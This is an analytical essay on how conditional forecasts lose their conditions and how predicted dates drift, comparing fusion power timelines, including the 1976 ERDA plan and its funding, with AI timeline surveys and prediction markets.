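# What receding fusion timelines teach about reading conditional AI forecasts

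## What a conditional forecast says, and why fusion is the usual warning

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. British physicists began experiments toward a fusion reactor in 1947, and the US government has funded such research since 1951, but no fusion plant yet supplies power to a grid. Researchers, officials and companies have predicted many dates for the first one. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now give dates too, and their critics often cite fusion as a warning. Whether the warning is fair depends on what the fusion forecasters claimed, and some of their best-known forecasts were conditional, meaning that they applied only if certain conditions were met.

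Most people meet the warning as a joke: fusion is thirty years away, and always will be. The oldest printing that Popik gives in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* is from BusinessWeek in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park repeated the line and added that the figure now seemed to be sixty. The complaint itself is older. In the 1970s, according to the Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), physicists were already calling fusion a very reliable science, since a reactor was always twenty years off. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power’s future*, has a steeper version, from sixty years around the field. When the research programs were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away; when they were twenty years old, it was twenty years away, and so on. In the ordinary joke the date recedes by one year for every year that passes. On Turchi's account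 it recedes by two. (He is recalling briefings he heard, so this is testimony and not a count.)

Fusion researchers usually reply that the time needed to build a reactor always depended on funding. In Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions* (2012), a group at MIT estimated that a reactor was about $80 billion of worldwide funding away. They conceded that a few predictions in the 1950s were over-optimistic, but blamed the later delay on budget cuts since the end of the 1970s. As evidence, they cited a 1976 US government plan that gave a different path to a reactor for each of several budgets, and no reactor at all under the lowest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, planners in that decade were offering fusion in fifteen to thirty years, depending on the money. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, also blames funding in *Why Fusion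 was Always 30 Years Away*, saying that for much of the time governments funded the work at a "sub-critical level". He dates the collapse of the budgets to the late 1980s, when oil prices fell, which is most of a decade after the MIT group says the cuts began.

### The lost "if"

The joke and the reply mostly address different claims, because the forecast loses its condition when people repeat it. A physicist estimates that economical fusion would take thirty years if the government funds the program as planned. Other people repeat this as "fusion in thirty years". The government doesn't fund the program as planned, and thirty years later the physicist seems to have been wrong about an unconditional forecast that he or she never made. Defenders of fusion make this point whenever the joke comes up online. Sceptics reasonably answer that people were already promising fusion within twenty years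 in the 1950s, long before anyone drew up the plan that the government didn't fund.

The physicist in this story made a conditional forecast, which holds only if a stated condition is met. The people who repeated it turned it into an unconditional forecast, which states what will happen after accounting for the chance that each condition fails. Economists use the same two terms. John Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) gives an example of a conditional question: how much more would the economy produce if Congress passed a trillion-dollar stimulus? In his summary of the essay, Cochrane writes that economists are not very good at saying what will happen but pretty good at saying what a given policy would do.

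A standard formula of probability connects the two kinds of forecast:

P(A) = P(A|C) P(C) + P(A|not C) P(not C)

Here A is the event, such as a working fusion plant by a certain year, and C is the condition, such as the government fully funding the program. P(A) is the unconditional probability of the plant. P(A|C), read "the probability of A given C", is the probability of the plant if the government fully funds the program, and P(A|not C) is the probability if it does not. P(C) and P(not C) are the probabilities that the government does and does not fully fund the program, and they add up to 1.

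In an invented example, a physicist gives the plant a 70% chance with funding and a 5% chance without it, and puts the chance of funding at 10%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.115, or about 12%. So the physicist can honestly tell a funding committee "probably, if you pay for it" and a friend "probably not".

Someone who hears only the 70% cannot work out the 12%. A listener who also knows that the chance of getting the money is one in ten can only place the plant's overall chance between 7% and 97%, depending on how likely the plant is without the money. Forecasters often leave out that last chance. The 1976 planners supplied something close to it, since they expected no reactor from the lowest budget. When several budgets are possible, the sum has one term for each, which is the chance of the plant at that budget times the chance of getting that budget.

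P(A|C) can also mislead because it can be high even if C does not help cause A. Cochrane points out that the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, is a good signal of coming recessions, but that a government does not change the recession by changing the slope. Fusion funding could work in a similar way. If governments more readily fund programs that are already going well, well-funded programs will reach their goals more often than others, even where the extra money did little. A researcher who asks for a budget is making a stronger claim, that the money itself would bring the plant closer.

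### When the condition fails

If the funding never comes and the fusion plant is not built, that outcome neither confirms nor refutes the conditional forecast. A physicist who was right about what the funding would achieve and one who was wildly optimistic would both have expected it, so neither earns credit or blame for the date.

The economist Robin Hanson took up this difficulty in the same debate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected experts' long-term political and economic forecasts and found that experts with one main analytical tool did worse than those who used many. Cochrane defended the one-tool experts by saying that they excel at conditional forecasts, which Tetlock had not studied. Hanson replied, in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), that a tester can score conditional forecasts by finding out which conditions came true and scoring the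 forecasts that depended on those. But if one condition in ten comes true, the tester needs ten times as many forecasts to end up with the same number of usable ones, and Tetlock's study had already taken a huge effort.

There are not that many fusion forecasts to score. There was one large American plan in 1976, with a handful of budgets, at most one of which could come true. Well-known forecasters also have little reason to enter scored contests. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock imagined inviting a famous columnist to one, and concluded that the columnist would be risking a large reputation for little gain. Tetlock's own experts took part only after he promised them anonymity.

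The people behind any program that misses its date can look back and find something they lacked, such as money, staff or a cancelled machine, and use it to excuse the forecast. Paz-Soldan's "sub-critical" funding is open to this objection. He names no critical level, so the reactor's lateness becomes the evidence that funding fell short of it. He may well be right, but it is hard to say what would show him to be wrong. The 1976 planners' forecast is easier to test, because they wrote their budgets down beforehand and anyone can check whether the money came.

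Money is also only one kind of condition. Lyman Spitzer, who started the Princeton fusion program in 1951, planned a series of three machines. The last was to reach 100 million degrees and serve essentially as a prototype power reactor. He expected to have it running within a decade if the early work showed that controlled fusion was possible. US fusion funding then rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, according to the Institute for Progress. But the hot fuel escaped from the early machines far faster than theory predicted, and the third machine reached only about one million degrees. Lack of money does not seem to explain this failure. The condition that failed was physical, and a decision to fund the work could not have met it.

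### Four things to recover from a date

A reader who meets a date for fusion or for AI therefore has four things to find out before judging it:

- the milestone, meaning the exact event that the forecast is about;
- the condition, if there is one, and whether the forecaster fixed it in advance;
- the probability, since "2040" may be a forecaster's best guess, an even-odds date or the earliest date that he or she thinks possible;
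- the date of the statement, without which "thirty years away" has no meaning.

People lose track of a forecast's milestone as easily as its condition. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. By 1975 several laboratories had machines that did so on a very small scale. Bhabha was right if he meant machines like these, but badly wrong if he meant power stations.

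Knowing how fusion works helps show how far apart those two readings are. Atomic nuclei repel each other because they carry a positive charge. They fuse only when they collide hard enough to come within reach of the strong nuclear force, and such collisions require temperatures of tens or hundreds of millions of degrees. At that heat, atoms separate into a plasma of nuclei and electrons. Most designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this pair fuses most easily.

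The hard part is confining the plasma, which would cool if it touched a wall and would also melt the wall. The sun confines its plasma with gravity, which is too weak to do this in anything smaller than a star. On Earth, engineers either compress the fuel, often with lasers, so violently that it burns before it can fly apart, or hold it in place with magnetic fields, most often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. A machine's performance depends on the plasma's temperature, its density, and how long it stays confined.

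The usual measure of fusion progress is the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in to heat the fuel. The milestones fall roughly in order of increasing Q.

1. Scientific breakeven is a gain of 1. It is still far short of net electricity. The MIT group expected a plant to turn somewhere between 30% and 50% of its heat into electricity, and the plant's own heating systems, magnets and pumps would draw on that.
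2. A burning plasma gets most of its heat from its own fusion reactions. With deuterium and tritium about a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the fuel, so this happens above a gain of 5. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is meant to reach a gain of 10 and will generate no electricity.
3. Ignition is the state in which fusion reactions themselves keep the fuel hot enough to go on burning. (A tokamak power plant could do without it if its gain were high enough, so this rung is partly optional.)
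4. A demonstration plant is a first plant meant to supply electricity and lead to commercial plants. It would probably run at a loss.
5. Commercial power means plants that can compete on cost with other sources of electricity.

Much of the work needed for a fusion power plant goes beyond the physics results that make the news. The MIT group wanted disruptions, the sudden losses of plasma that are frequent in tokamak experiments, to happen less than once a year in a power plant. It also called for wall materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment and a way for the plant to breed its own tritium. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), which draws on almost six decades of work on fusion, criticizes publicity claiming that recent breakthroughs will lead to commercial energy within ten or twenty years.

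The MIT group's answers of 2012 contain several dates at once, and the four questions separate them:

| Milestone | Condition, stated or implied | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 at ITER | The official plan holds | 2028 or 2029 | None given |
| Demonstration plant | ITER succeeds on schedule | About 2040 | None given |
| Commercial plants | The demonstration plant works | About 2050 | None given |
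| Demonstration plant | The US pays for a crash program | About 2032 | "Probably" |

A journalist could have reported "fusion in twenty years", "in twenty-eight" or "in thirty-eight" from the same conversation, and each would have been a fair account of one row.

### Why AI milestones are harder to pin down

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Its conditions look much like those of a fusion forecast, such as enough money, enough computing power and no deliberate slowdown. Its milestones are harder to define than fusion gain, which is a ratio of two measured energies. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ over which work counts, whether the AI is compared with an ordinary person or an expert, and whether it must be doing the work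 or only be able to. As a result, two forecasters can give dates years apart while disagreeing about little except what AGI means.

The LessWrong discussion *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* also argues that physicists completely understand the laws governing fusion, so they can estimate how hard it is and rule out designs that have no chance, while nobody has equivalent laws for AGI. This difference is real, but it helps less with predicting dates than one might hope. Knowing the basic laws did not let Spitzer predict how his plasma would behave. When tokamaks began to do well around 1970, researchers improved them by building bigger ones and charting how performance grew with size, without really knowing why it did.

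Even past events in AI are hard to match to events in fusion. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, one commenter wrote that fusion had not yet had its "GPT-3 moment", referring to OpenAI's 2020 language model. Jeffrey Heninger asked what would count as one and proposed an experiment that demonstrates reactor-like conditions. The first commenter also raised a difference relevant to a forecast's conditions: people expect strong AI systems to play a growing part in making later ones, whereas the energy for building new fusion plants can come from any source.

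A question on the forecasting site Metaculus combines AI and fusion. *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024) concerns fusion's share of the world's energy, and 35 forecasters put the chance of that share exceeding 10% at 12%. Engineers can measure the share to a fraction of a percent, but the five years start when AGI arrives, so someone first has to decide which day that was.

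## How predicted dates have moved in fusion and in AI

The ordinary fusion joke and Turchi's steeper version are both claims about how fast a date recedes, so anyone can check them against the dates that people gave. The measure used here is date drift, the number of years by which a predicted date moves per calendar year that passes. If forecasters name the date D₁ in year t₁ and the date D₂ in year t₂, then

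drift = (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The drift is 0 if the date holds and 1 if it recedes as fast as time passes. It is negative if the date moves closer. Many people say "years away" instead of naming a date. With a for the number of years away, the same formula becomes

drift = 1 + (a₂ − a₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

If someone predicts in 2020 that fusion will come in 2040, and in 2030 that it will come in 2045, the predicted date has slipped five years in ten, a drift of 0.5. The wait has still shrunk from twenty years to fifteen, so an optimist can accurately cite the shorter wait and a sceptic the later date.

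A fair comparison of predicted dates should keep the milestone, the group of forecasters and the probability attached to the date the same. Hardly any of the records below do this, so most of the shifts they show are approximate.

A drift of 1 does not prove that the forecasters are wrong. Suppose a physicist thinks fusion is waiting for a breakthrough that has about a 2.3% chance of coming each year. Her even-odds date is then always thirty years off, in 1955 and in 2025. The chance of going seventy years without the breakthrough is (1/2)^(70/30), or about 20%, so seventy years of saying "thirty years" would be only moderately bad luck. This defence doesn't work for schedules with stages, which fusion planners mostly gave, because each finished stage ought to shorten the wait.

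### Fusion dates from 1951 to 1968

The first predicted dates for fusion were near-term, but they were for milestones short of supplying power to a grid. Spitzer put a prototype power reactor at about 1961, and Bhabha put the controlled release of fusion energy at 1975.

In *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, Temming quotes a February 1968 Science News item about David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years, and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. If development took all five years to begin, fusion power would have reached the grid between 1993 and 2003 on his forecast. The magazine's headline, "Power within 30 years", omitted the "could" and the last five years of the range.

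Between Spitzer's forecast and Rose's, made 17 years apart, the predicted date moved 37 years, from 1961 to the middle of Rose's range. That drift of 2.2 years per year is close to the two that Turchi remembers, but forecasts by two men of two different milestones are weak support for it. The next half-century looks more like the ordinary joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away. Temming, writing fifty years after Rose, gives 2040 as the earliest that optimists expected fusion plants on the grid, a drift of between 0.74 and 0.94 from Rose's range. This comparison is better than most because both dates are for power on the grid and both come from optimists.

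### A count of 45 publications

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) set out to test the joke that fusion is always decades away. They searched three research databases for texts on fusion energy with phrases such as "years away", followed references from one text to the next, and collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. From each they recorded the predicted number of years until one of two milestones, either a demonstration plant sending the first fusion power to a grid or the first commercial plant. If a text gave a range, they used the middle, and if it did not name the milestone, they judged from context. They note that this was not a systematic review.

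Takeda and colleagues then fitted a straight line and a curve to the predictions for each milestone. On the curves, the predicted wait grows from the 1980s, peaks, and then shrinks. It peaked in 2001 for commercial plants, at 53.0 years, and in 2006 for demonstration plants, at 29.2 years. They offer a replacement for the joke: fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, and 27.8 years away ten years ago, and is now only 17.8 years away.

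Over the last twenty of those years the drift is

1 + (17.8 − 28.3) / 20 = 0.475

or about 0.48. The wait shrank by roughly half a year per year, and the date slipped by the other half. If this continued, the wait would reach zero after 17.8 / 0.525 years, which is about 34. (In general, a wait of a years with a constant drift d below 1 runs out after a / (1 − d) years.) Fusion would then arrive around 2057, when the same scientists' current date is about 2041.

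The trouble with this extrapolation is that it depends almost entirely on the starting year. Taken one decade at a time, the drift was 1.9, then 0.95, then 0. Over the full thirty years it was 0.95, which is very nearly the joke. The fitted lines and curves give still other answers:

| What continues after 2023 | Year in which the wait reaches zero |
|---|---|
| The drift since 2013 (0) | 2041 |
| The drift since 2003 (0.48) | 2057 |
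| The drift since 1993 (0.95) | 2379 |
| The straight line for demonstration plants | About 2105 |
| The curve for demonstration plants | About 2031 |

The curve is a parabola, and it also reaches zero in about 1981 when extended backward. The straight line for commercial plants reaches zero in about 2100, five years before the line for demonstration plants does. None of these dates has any value as a forecast.

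The slopes of the straight lines imply a drift of 0.75 for demonstration plants and 0.57 for commercial ones, but neither slope is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17). The data are compatible with a flat line, as in the joke. The curves fit significantly better. The review therefore supports the claim that pessimism rose and then fell, but only weakly supports the claim that fusion is closer than it was in 1985.

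Takeda and colleagues counted 45 texts as forecasts, but about a dozen of them only repeat the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. One author complained in 2003 that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy, and a 2011 book aimed to dispel the notion that it is always 50 years away. Both were recorded as 50-year forecasts. The researchers reasoned that people who choose to quote a number probably share the feeling behind it, which is hard to believe of the book. This affects the commercial curve in particular, because the number in the joke has changed. It was 25 or 30 in the 1986 text, 50 in those from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 on. Some of the rise and fall in scientists' pessimism may therefore only reflect changes in the joke's wording.

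The demonstration data contain fewer jokes, but some recent entries are for other milestones or are earliest possible dates. One entry counts a burning plasma, scheduled for 2035 "at the earliest", as a demonstration plant 15 years away. Another gives a wait of eight years, based on a statement that most fusion companies expected no power on any grid until the 2030s at the earliest. Treating earliest dates as best guesses makes recent predicted waits look shorter than they were. Several recent dates also come from companies that were raising money.

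Takeda has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion engineering startup, as he mentions in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. In the same comment, from May 2026, he repeated the fall from 28.3 to 17.8 years but left out the earlier figure of 19.3. He also still gave 17.8 as the current figure three years after the review. Taken literally, this means the predicted date moved one year later for each year that passed, a drift of 1.

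Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, are much more pessimistic. They plotted similar forecasts, made between 1986 and 2025 and compiled by others, and concluded that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not become available "in the foreseeable future". Their plot has the year of the forecast on the horizontal axis and the predicted date on the vertical, with straight lines through the demonstration and the commercial forecasts. The slope of each line is the drift, and fusion arrives where the line meets the diagonal on which the two years are equal. The straight lines in the Takeda review, which run out around 2100, would support the same conclusion. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether one fits a line or a curve to a few dozen scattered points.

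Rafelski and Steinmetz also have a stake. They favor rival approaches, such as using lasers to fuse protons with boron, and call ITER the primary obstacle to newer ideas. They are more optimistic about those ideas, and would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039. That is 13 years from the time of writing, which is shorter than the wait Takeda celebrates.

### AI dates before the surveys

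Some early AI forecasts were also too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this with other failures. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Between Simon's 1965 prediction and Moravec's, the predicted date moved 25 years in 23, a drift of about 1.1. Since the site collects only predictions that failed or are still open, it can't show how common such optimism was.

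In a broader 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts did not differ much from anyone else. If people keep choosing that gap whatever the year, the predicted date moves back one year for every year that passes, which is a drift of 1. On this evidence, the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away applied equally to AI.

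In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which the archive takes to mean by 1997. The archive also includes a remark attributed to him in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Even with the full eight years, the predicted date moved from 1997 to 1978, a drift of about −6. No such machine existed by 1978. A negative drift shows that forecasters have become more optimistic, which can happen without good reason.

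### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, some surveys have been large enough to show more than the opinions of a few famous people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third in a series, which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues answered in October 2023. The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimated when this would become feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines, and were told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Their answers are therefore conditional forecasts, though the condition is mild.

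Each respondent gave three pairs of answers, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 50% date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Forecast | Period | Earlier date | Later date | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 50% date | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | 2060 | −0.2 |
| All tasks, 50% date | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | 2047 | −13 |
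| All tasks, 10% date | 2016 to 2023 | 2025 | 2027 | +0.3 |
| All occupations, 50% date | 2016 to 2022 | 2138 | 2164 | +4.3 |
| All occupations, 50% date | 2022 to 2023 | 2164 | 2116 | −48 |

The middle date hardly changed for six years, then became 13 years earlier in a little over one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 10% date did not become earlier too. Researchers in 2023 thought very early arrival slightly less likely than researchers in 2016 had, even though their middle date was 14 years earlier.

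A 2019 survey complicates the account of a quiet period. Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The group's combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, a drift of +4.7 years per year. Researchers first contacted in 2019 gave 2060. Two samples of the same profession, asked the same question in the same year, therefore gave dates 16 years apart, a larger gap than the 2023 drop in predicted dates.

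The wording of the question matters even more. Respondents' forecast for when machines could do every job better and more cheaply is about seventy years later than their forecast for every task, although the two questions sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest it may be because only the tasks question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Forecasts were also later when respondents were given years and asked for probabilities (34 years away) than when they were given probabilities and asked for years (17 years away).

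Still, the change from 2022 to 2023 was probably a real change of opinion, and its direction deserves much more trust than any of the dates. The change was statistically significant among respondents who were given fixed probabilities. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but researchers from the new ones held similar views. Even the question wording that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with the combined figure of 37 in 2022.

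### Forecasts on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus started to change their minds earlier. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026) gives the site's median date for AGI as 2060 in 2020, 2032 or 2033 through most of 2025, and 2031 in February 2026. The drift was therefore about −5.5 for the first five years and has been about −2 since the middle of 2025. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, describes a steeper fall, from about fifty years away to about five within a five-year window, which would be a drift of −8. The fusion record after 1985 contains nothing like either fall. Even in the best decade in the Takeda review, the predicted date only stayed the same.

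By late June 2026 the forecast dates had moved slightly closer again. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which combines questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, gave a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. These figures imply even odds by some point in 2029. They come from separate questions and are slightly inconsistent (80% before 2039, but 78% before 2040), so a shift of about a year means little.

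Ord's main point is that a median leaves out most of what forecasters think. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He also notes that forecasters have moved their dates in different directions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, known for short timelines, has moved his dates later since 2023, while Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, known for long ones, has moved his earlier.

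AGI also gets harder to recognize as it approaches. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountain, which has a clear outline from the valley but not from inside. He mentions a February 2026 article in Nature arguing that existing AI already counted as AGI, though he would set a higher standard. If, as AI improves, people raise their standard without saying so, their predicted dates will move later even if progress is as fast as they expected.

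*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey here, comes from a company with much to gain from high expectations. It found in October 2026 that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff see more of the technology than the public does and own more of the stock, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

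### Solving a famous open problem

Forecasts for named tasks are easier to score. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers gave the latest date to solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They put it 27 years away, in 2050. They expected AI to routinely produce theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The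 proof came 24 years before the date the researchers had predicted.

Whether the milestone itself has arrived depends on the wording. The survey asked about AI that is given a list of problems and solves one "without more input from humans". Alpöge did provide input. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other forecasters had worded the milestone differently:

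| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast | Met by the Riemann proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a famous open problem with no further human input | Even odds by 2050 | Arguably not |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 | Yes |
| Metaculus | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 | Not before publication, and arguably not then |
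| AI Digest, June 2026 | Anthropic solves a Millennium problem by December | 23% | Yes, on its plain meaning |

The 60% is the median answer in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters that began in June 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave an 81% likelihood by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. The Metaculus date comes from only 17 forecasters on the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), whose combined forecast gave a 25% chance of this happening before 2030.

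A strict reader can therefore say that the 2023 forecast is still open. That seems right for scoring, but it does little to defend the forecast. Researchers expected to wait until 2050, and after three years the only human contribution left was a mathematician's guidance in the earlier part of the work. One early arrival can't refute a 50% date, since someone whose even-odds year is 2050 may still allow some chance of 2026. People are also discussing this task, out of 39, because it came early. The June 2026 forecast is harder to excuse because it was made only five months before the proof, when forecasters could watch AI solving other problems, and they still gave less than one chance in four.

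Predicted dates for the other tasks in the surveys have not moved steadily closer. In the 2025 version of their paper, Grace and colleagues compare predictions for the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with later answers, and find that the dates for 15 tasks had moved later and those for three had moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for tasks common to both surveys moved one year closer on average, while the date for doing all tasks moved 13 years closer. This difference is hard to explain if researchers were basing their forecasts for all tasks on their forecasts for individual ones.

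Shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) had earlier underestimated progress on three standard tests, of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored a set of predictions from that January. By early March, the prediction for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time looked clearly too low. The prediction that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year had arguably failed too, though the author found the case more ambiguous on a second look.

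By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Half of those forecasters also expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Predicting one year of test scores correctly is decent evidence that they follow the field closely, but much weaker evidence about whether the 2030 date will hold.

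## The 1976 US fusion plan and its five budgets

Date drift measures how far a predicted date has moved, but not why. Fusion researchers mostly blame a lack of money. The 1976 US plan is the best place to check this explanation, because the planners wrote down budgets, machines and dates before anyone knew what Congress would pay. The program never got the money that the later dates depended on. But a lack of money may not be the whole explanation, because the program also missed an early milestone that it had the money for.

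The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* in 1976. The plan covers magnetic fusion but not laser fusion. Its milestone is a demonstration plant that produces power safely, reliably and at a competitive cost, with a design that companies could readily turn into commercial reactors.

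### The five Program Logics

ERDA prepared five scenarios because, as the planners put it, other people decide how much the country needs fusion and how much to spend on it. The planners called the scenarios Program Logics I to V. The costs below are in constant 1978 dollars and run from fiscal year 1978 until the demonstration plant starts.

| Program Logic | How the money flows | Demonstration plant | Total cost | Highest yearly budget |
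|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, level-of-effort research | An arbitrary level, to build basic understanding | Perhaps never | None given | None given |
| II, moderately expanding | Budgets grow, but new projects wait for free money | About 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.86 billion |
| III, aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $1.04 billion |
| IV, accelerated | New projects start once someone defines the need | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion | $1.33 billion |
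| V, maximum effective effort | Officials grant every reasonable request at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | Over $2 billion |

The total cost hardly changes from Logic II to Logic IV. Logic IV, the accelerated program, spends more each year than Logic II, the moderate one, but it finishes about twelve years sooner and costs $1.5 billion less overall. Logics II, III and IV each spend between $5.1 billion and $5.7 billion on building machines and facilities. The difference comes from operations and equipment, which cost $11.1 billion over the 28 years of Logic II and $9.1 billion over the 16 years of Logic IV. Logic V, by contrast, nearly doubles construction spending, to $10.8 billion, and brings the plant forward by about three years.

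On ERDA's figures, fusion is a fixed number of dollars away only within a limited range of budgets, where the budget sets only the speed. More than two-thirds of the money in Logic II goes on operations and equipment, and a program that can fund only those can go on for decades without building the next machine. This is presumably why the planners gave Logic I no date, writing that at its pace a practical fusion system "might never be built".

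The other dates are also worded tentatively. Under Logic II a plant "might operate" early in the 21st century. Logics III and IV "would be aimed at" their dates, and a plant around 1990 "would be the program goal" of Logic V. ERDA attached no probability to any of these dates. They read more like targets the planners thought feasible than even-odds forecasts, so quoting 1998 as the year the planners expected fusion slightly overstates their claim.

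### The condition that the physics had to meet

People who cite the plan rarely mention that its dates also depended on experimental results. ERDA counted physics and engineering results among the variables that set the program's pace, alongside funding. In 1979 officials were to grade the tokamak's physics and its engineering as good, fair or poor, and the grades would determine which machine came next. Within the aggressive Logic III alone, ERDA worked out several paths for the tokamak:

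| Path after the 1979 assessment | Machines before the plant, with completion dates | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Two experimental power reactors (1985 and 1990) | 1995 |
| Reference | A test reactor (1985), then an experimental power reactor (1991) | 1998 |
| Pessimistic | Another large hydrogen experiment (1984), a test reactor (1991), then an experimental power reactor (1997) | 2005 |
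| Reassessment | None until officials look again in 1982 | No date |

So results could move the date by ten years with the budget policy unchanged, compared with a range of fifteen years from Logic II to Logic V. A pessimistic assessment under Logic III led to 2005, the same year as the moderate budget with the results ERDA expected. The reassessment path had no date, so in this respect poor physics could be as bad for the schedule as Logic I.

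Even putting off the choice of test reactor from 1979 to 1983 could delay the plant from 1998 to 2004. The plant might then be a magnetic mirror, a rival to the tokamak that holds plasma in a tube with strong magnetic fields at the ends. If the tokamak lost out altogether, the planners put a mirror plant at about 2004 and one based on the other designs at about 2007.

ERDA noted that the program could also reach the same dates with less money, or earlier dates with the same money, if it accepted more risk by building each machine on less evidence from the last. The most quoted forecast was a tokamak demonstration plant in 1998, and most people remember only that it depended on the government paying for Logic III. It also depended, roughly, on the experiments going about as well as expected and on officials not waiting for more certainty before each step.

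### What the government paid

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history prepared for Congress, lists appropriations for magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000. Converting these figures to 1978 dollars, using the price index implied by Rowberg's table, makes them comparable with the plan's yearly budgets.

| Fiscal years | Paid | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
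| 1978 to 1980 | $0.94 billion | $0.92 billion | $1.36 billion |
| 1981 to 1990 | $2.50 billion | $4.84 billion | $7.58 billion |
| 1991 to 1998 | $1.10 billion | $5.19 billion | $6.56 billion |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $15.5 billion |

By 1998, when the Logic III plant was to start, the government had paid about 29% of that program's cost and only about 41% of what the slower Logic II would have received by then. The defenders of fusion are plainly right that the funding condition was not met.

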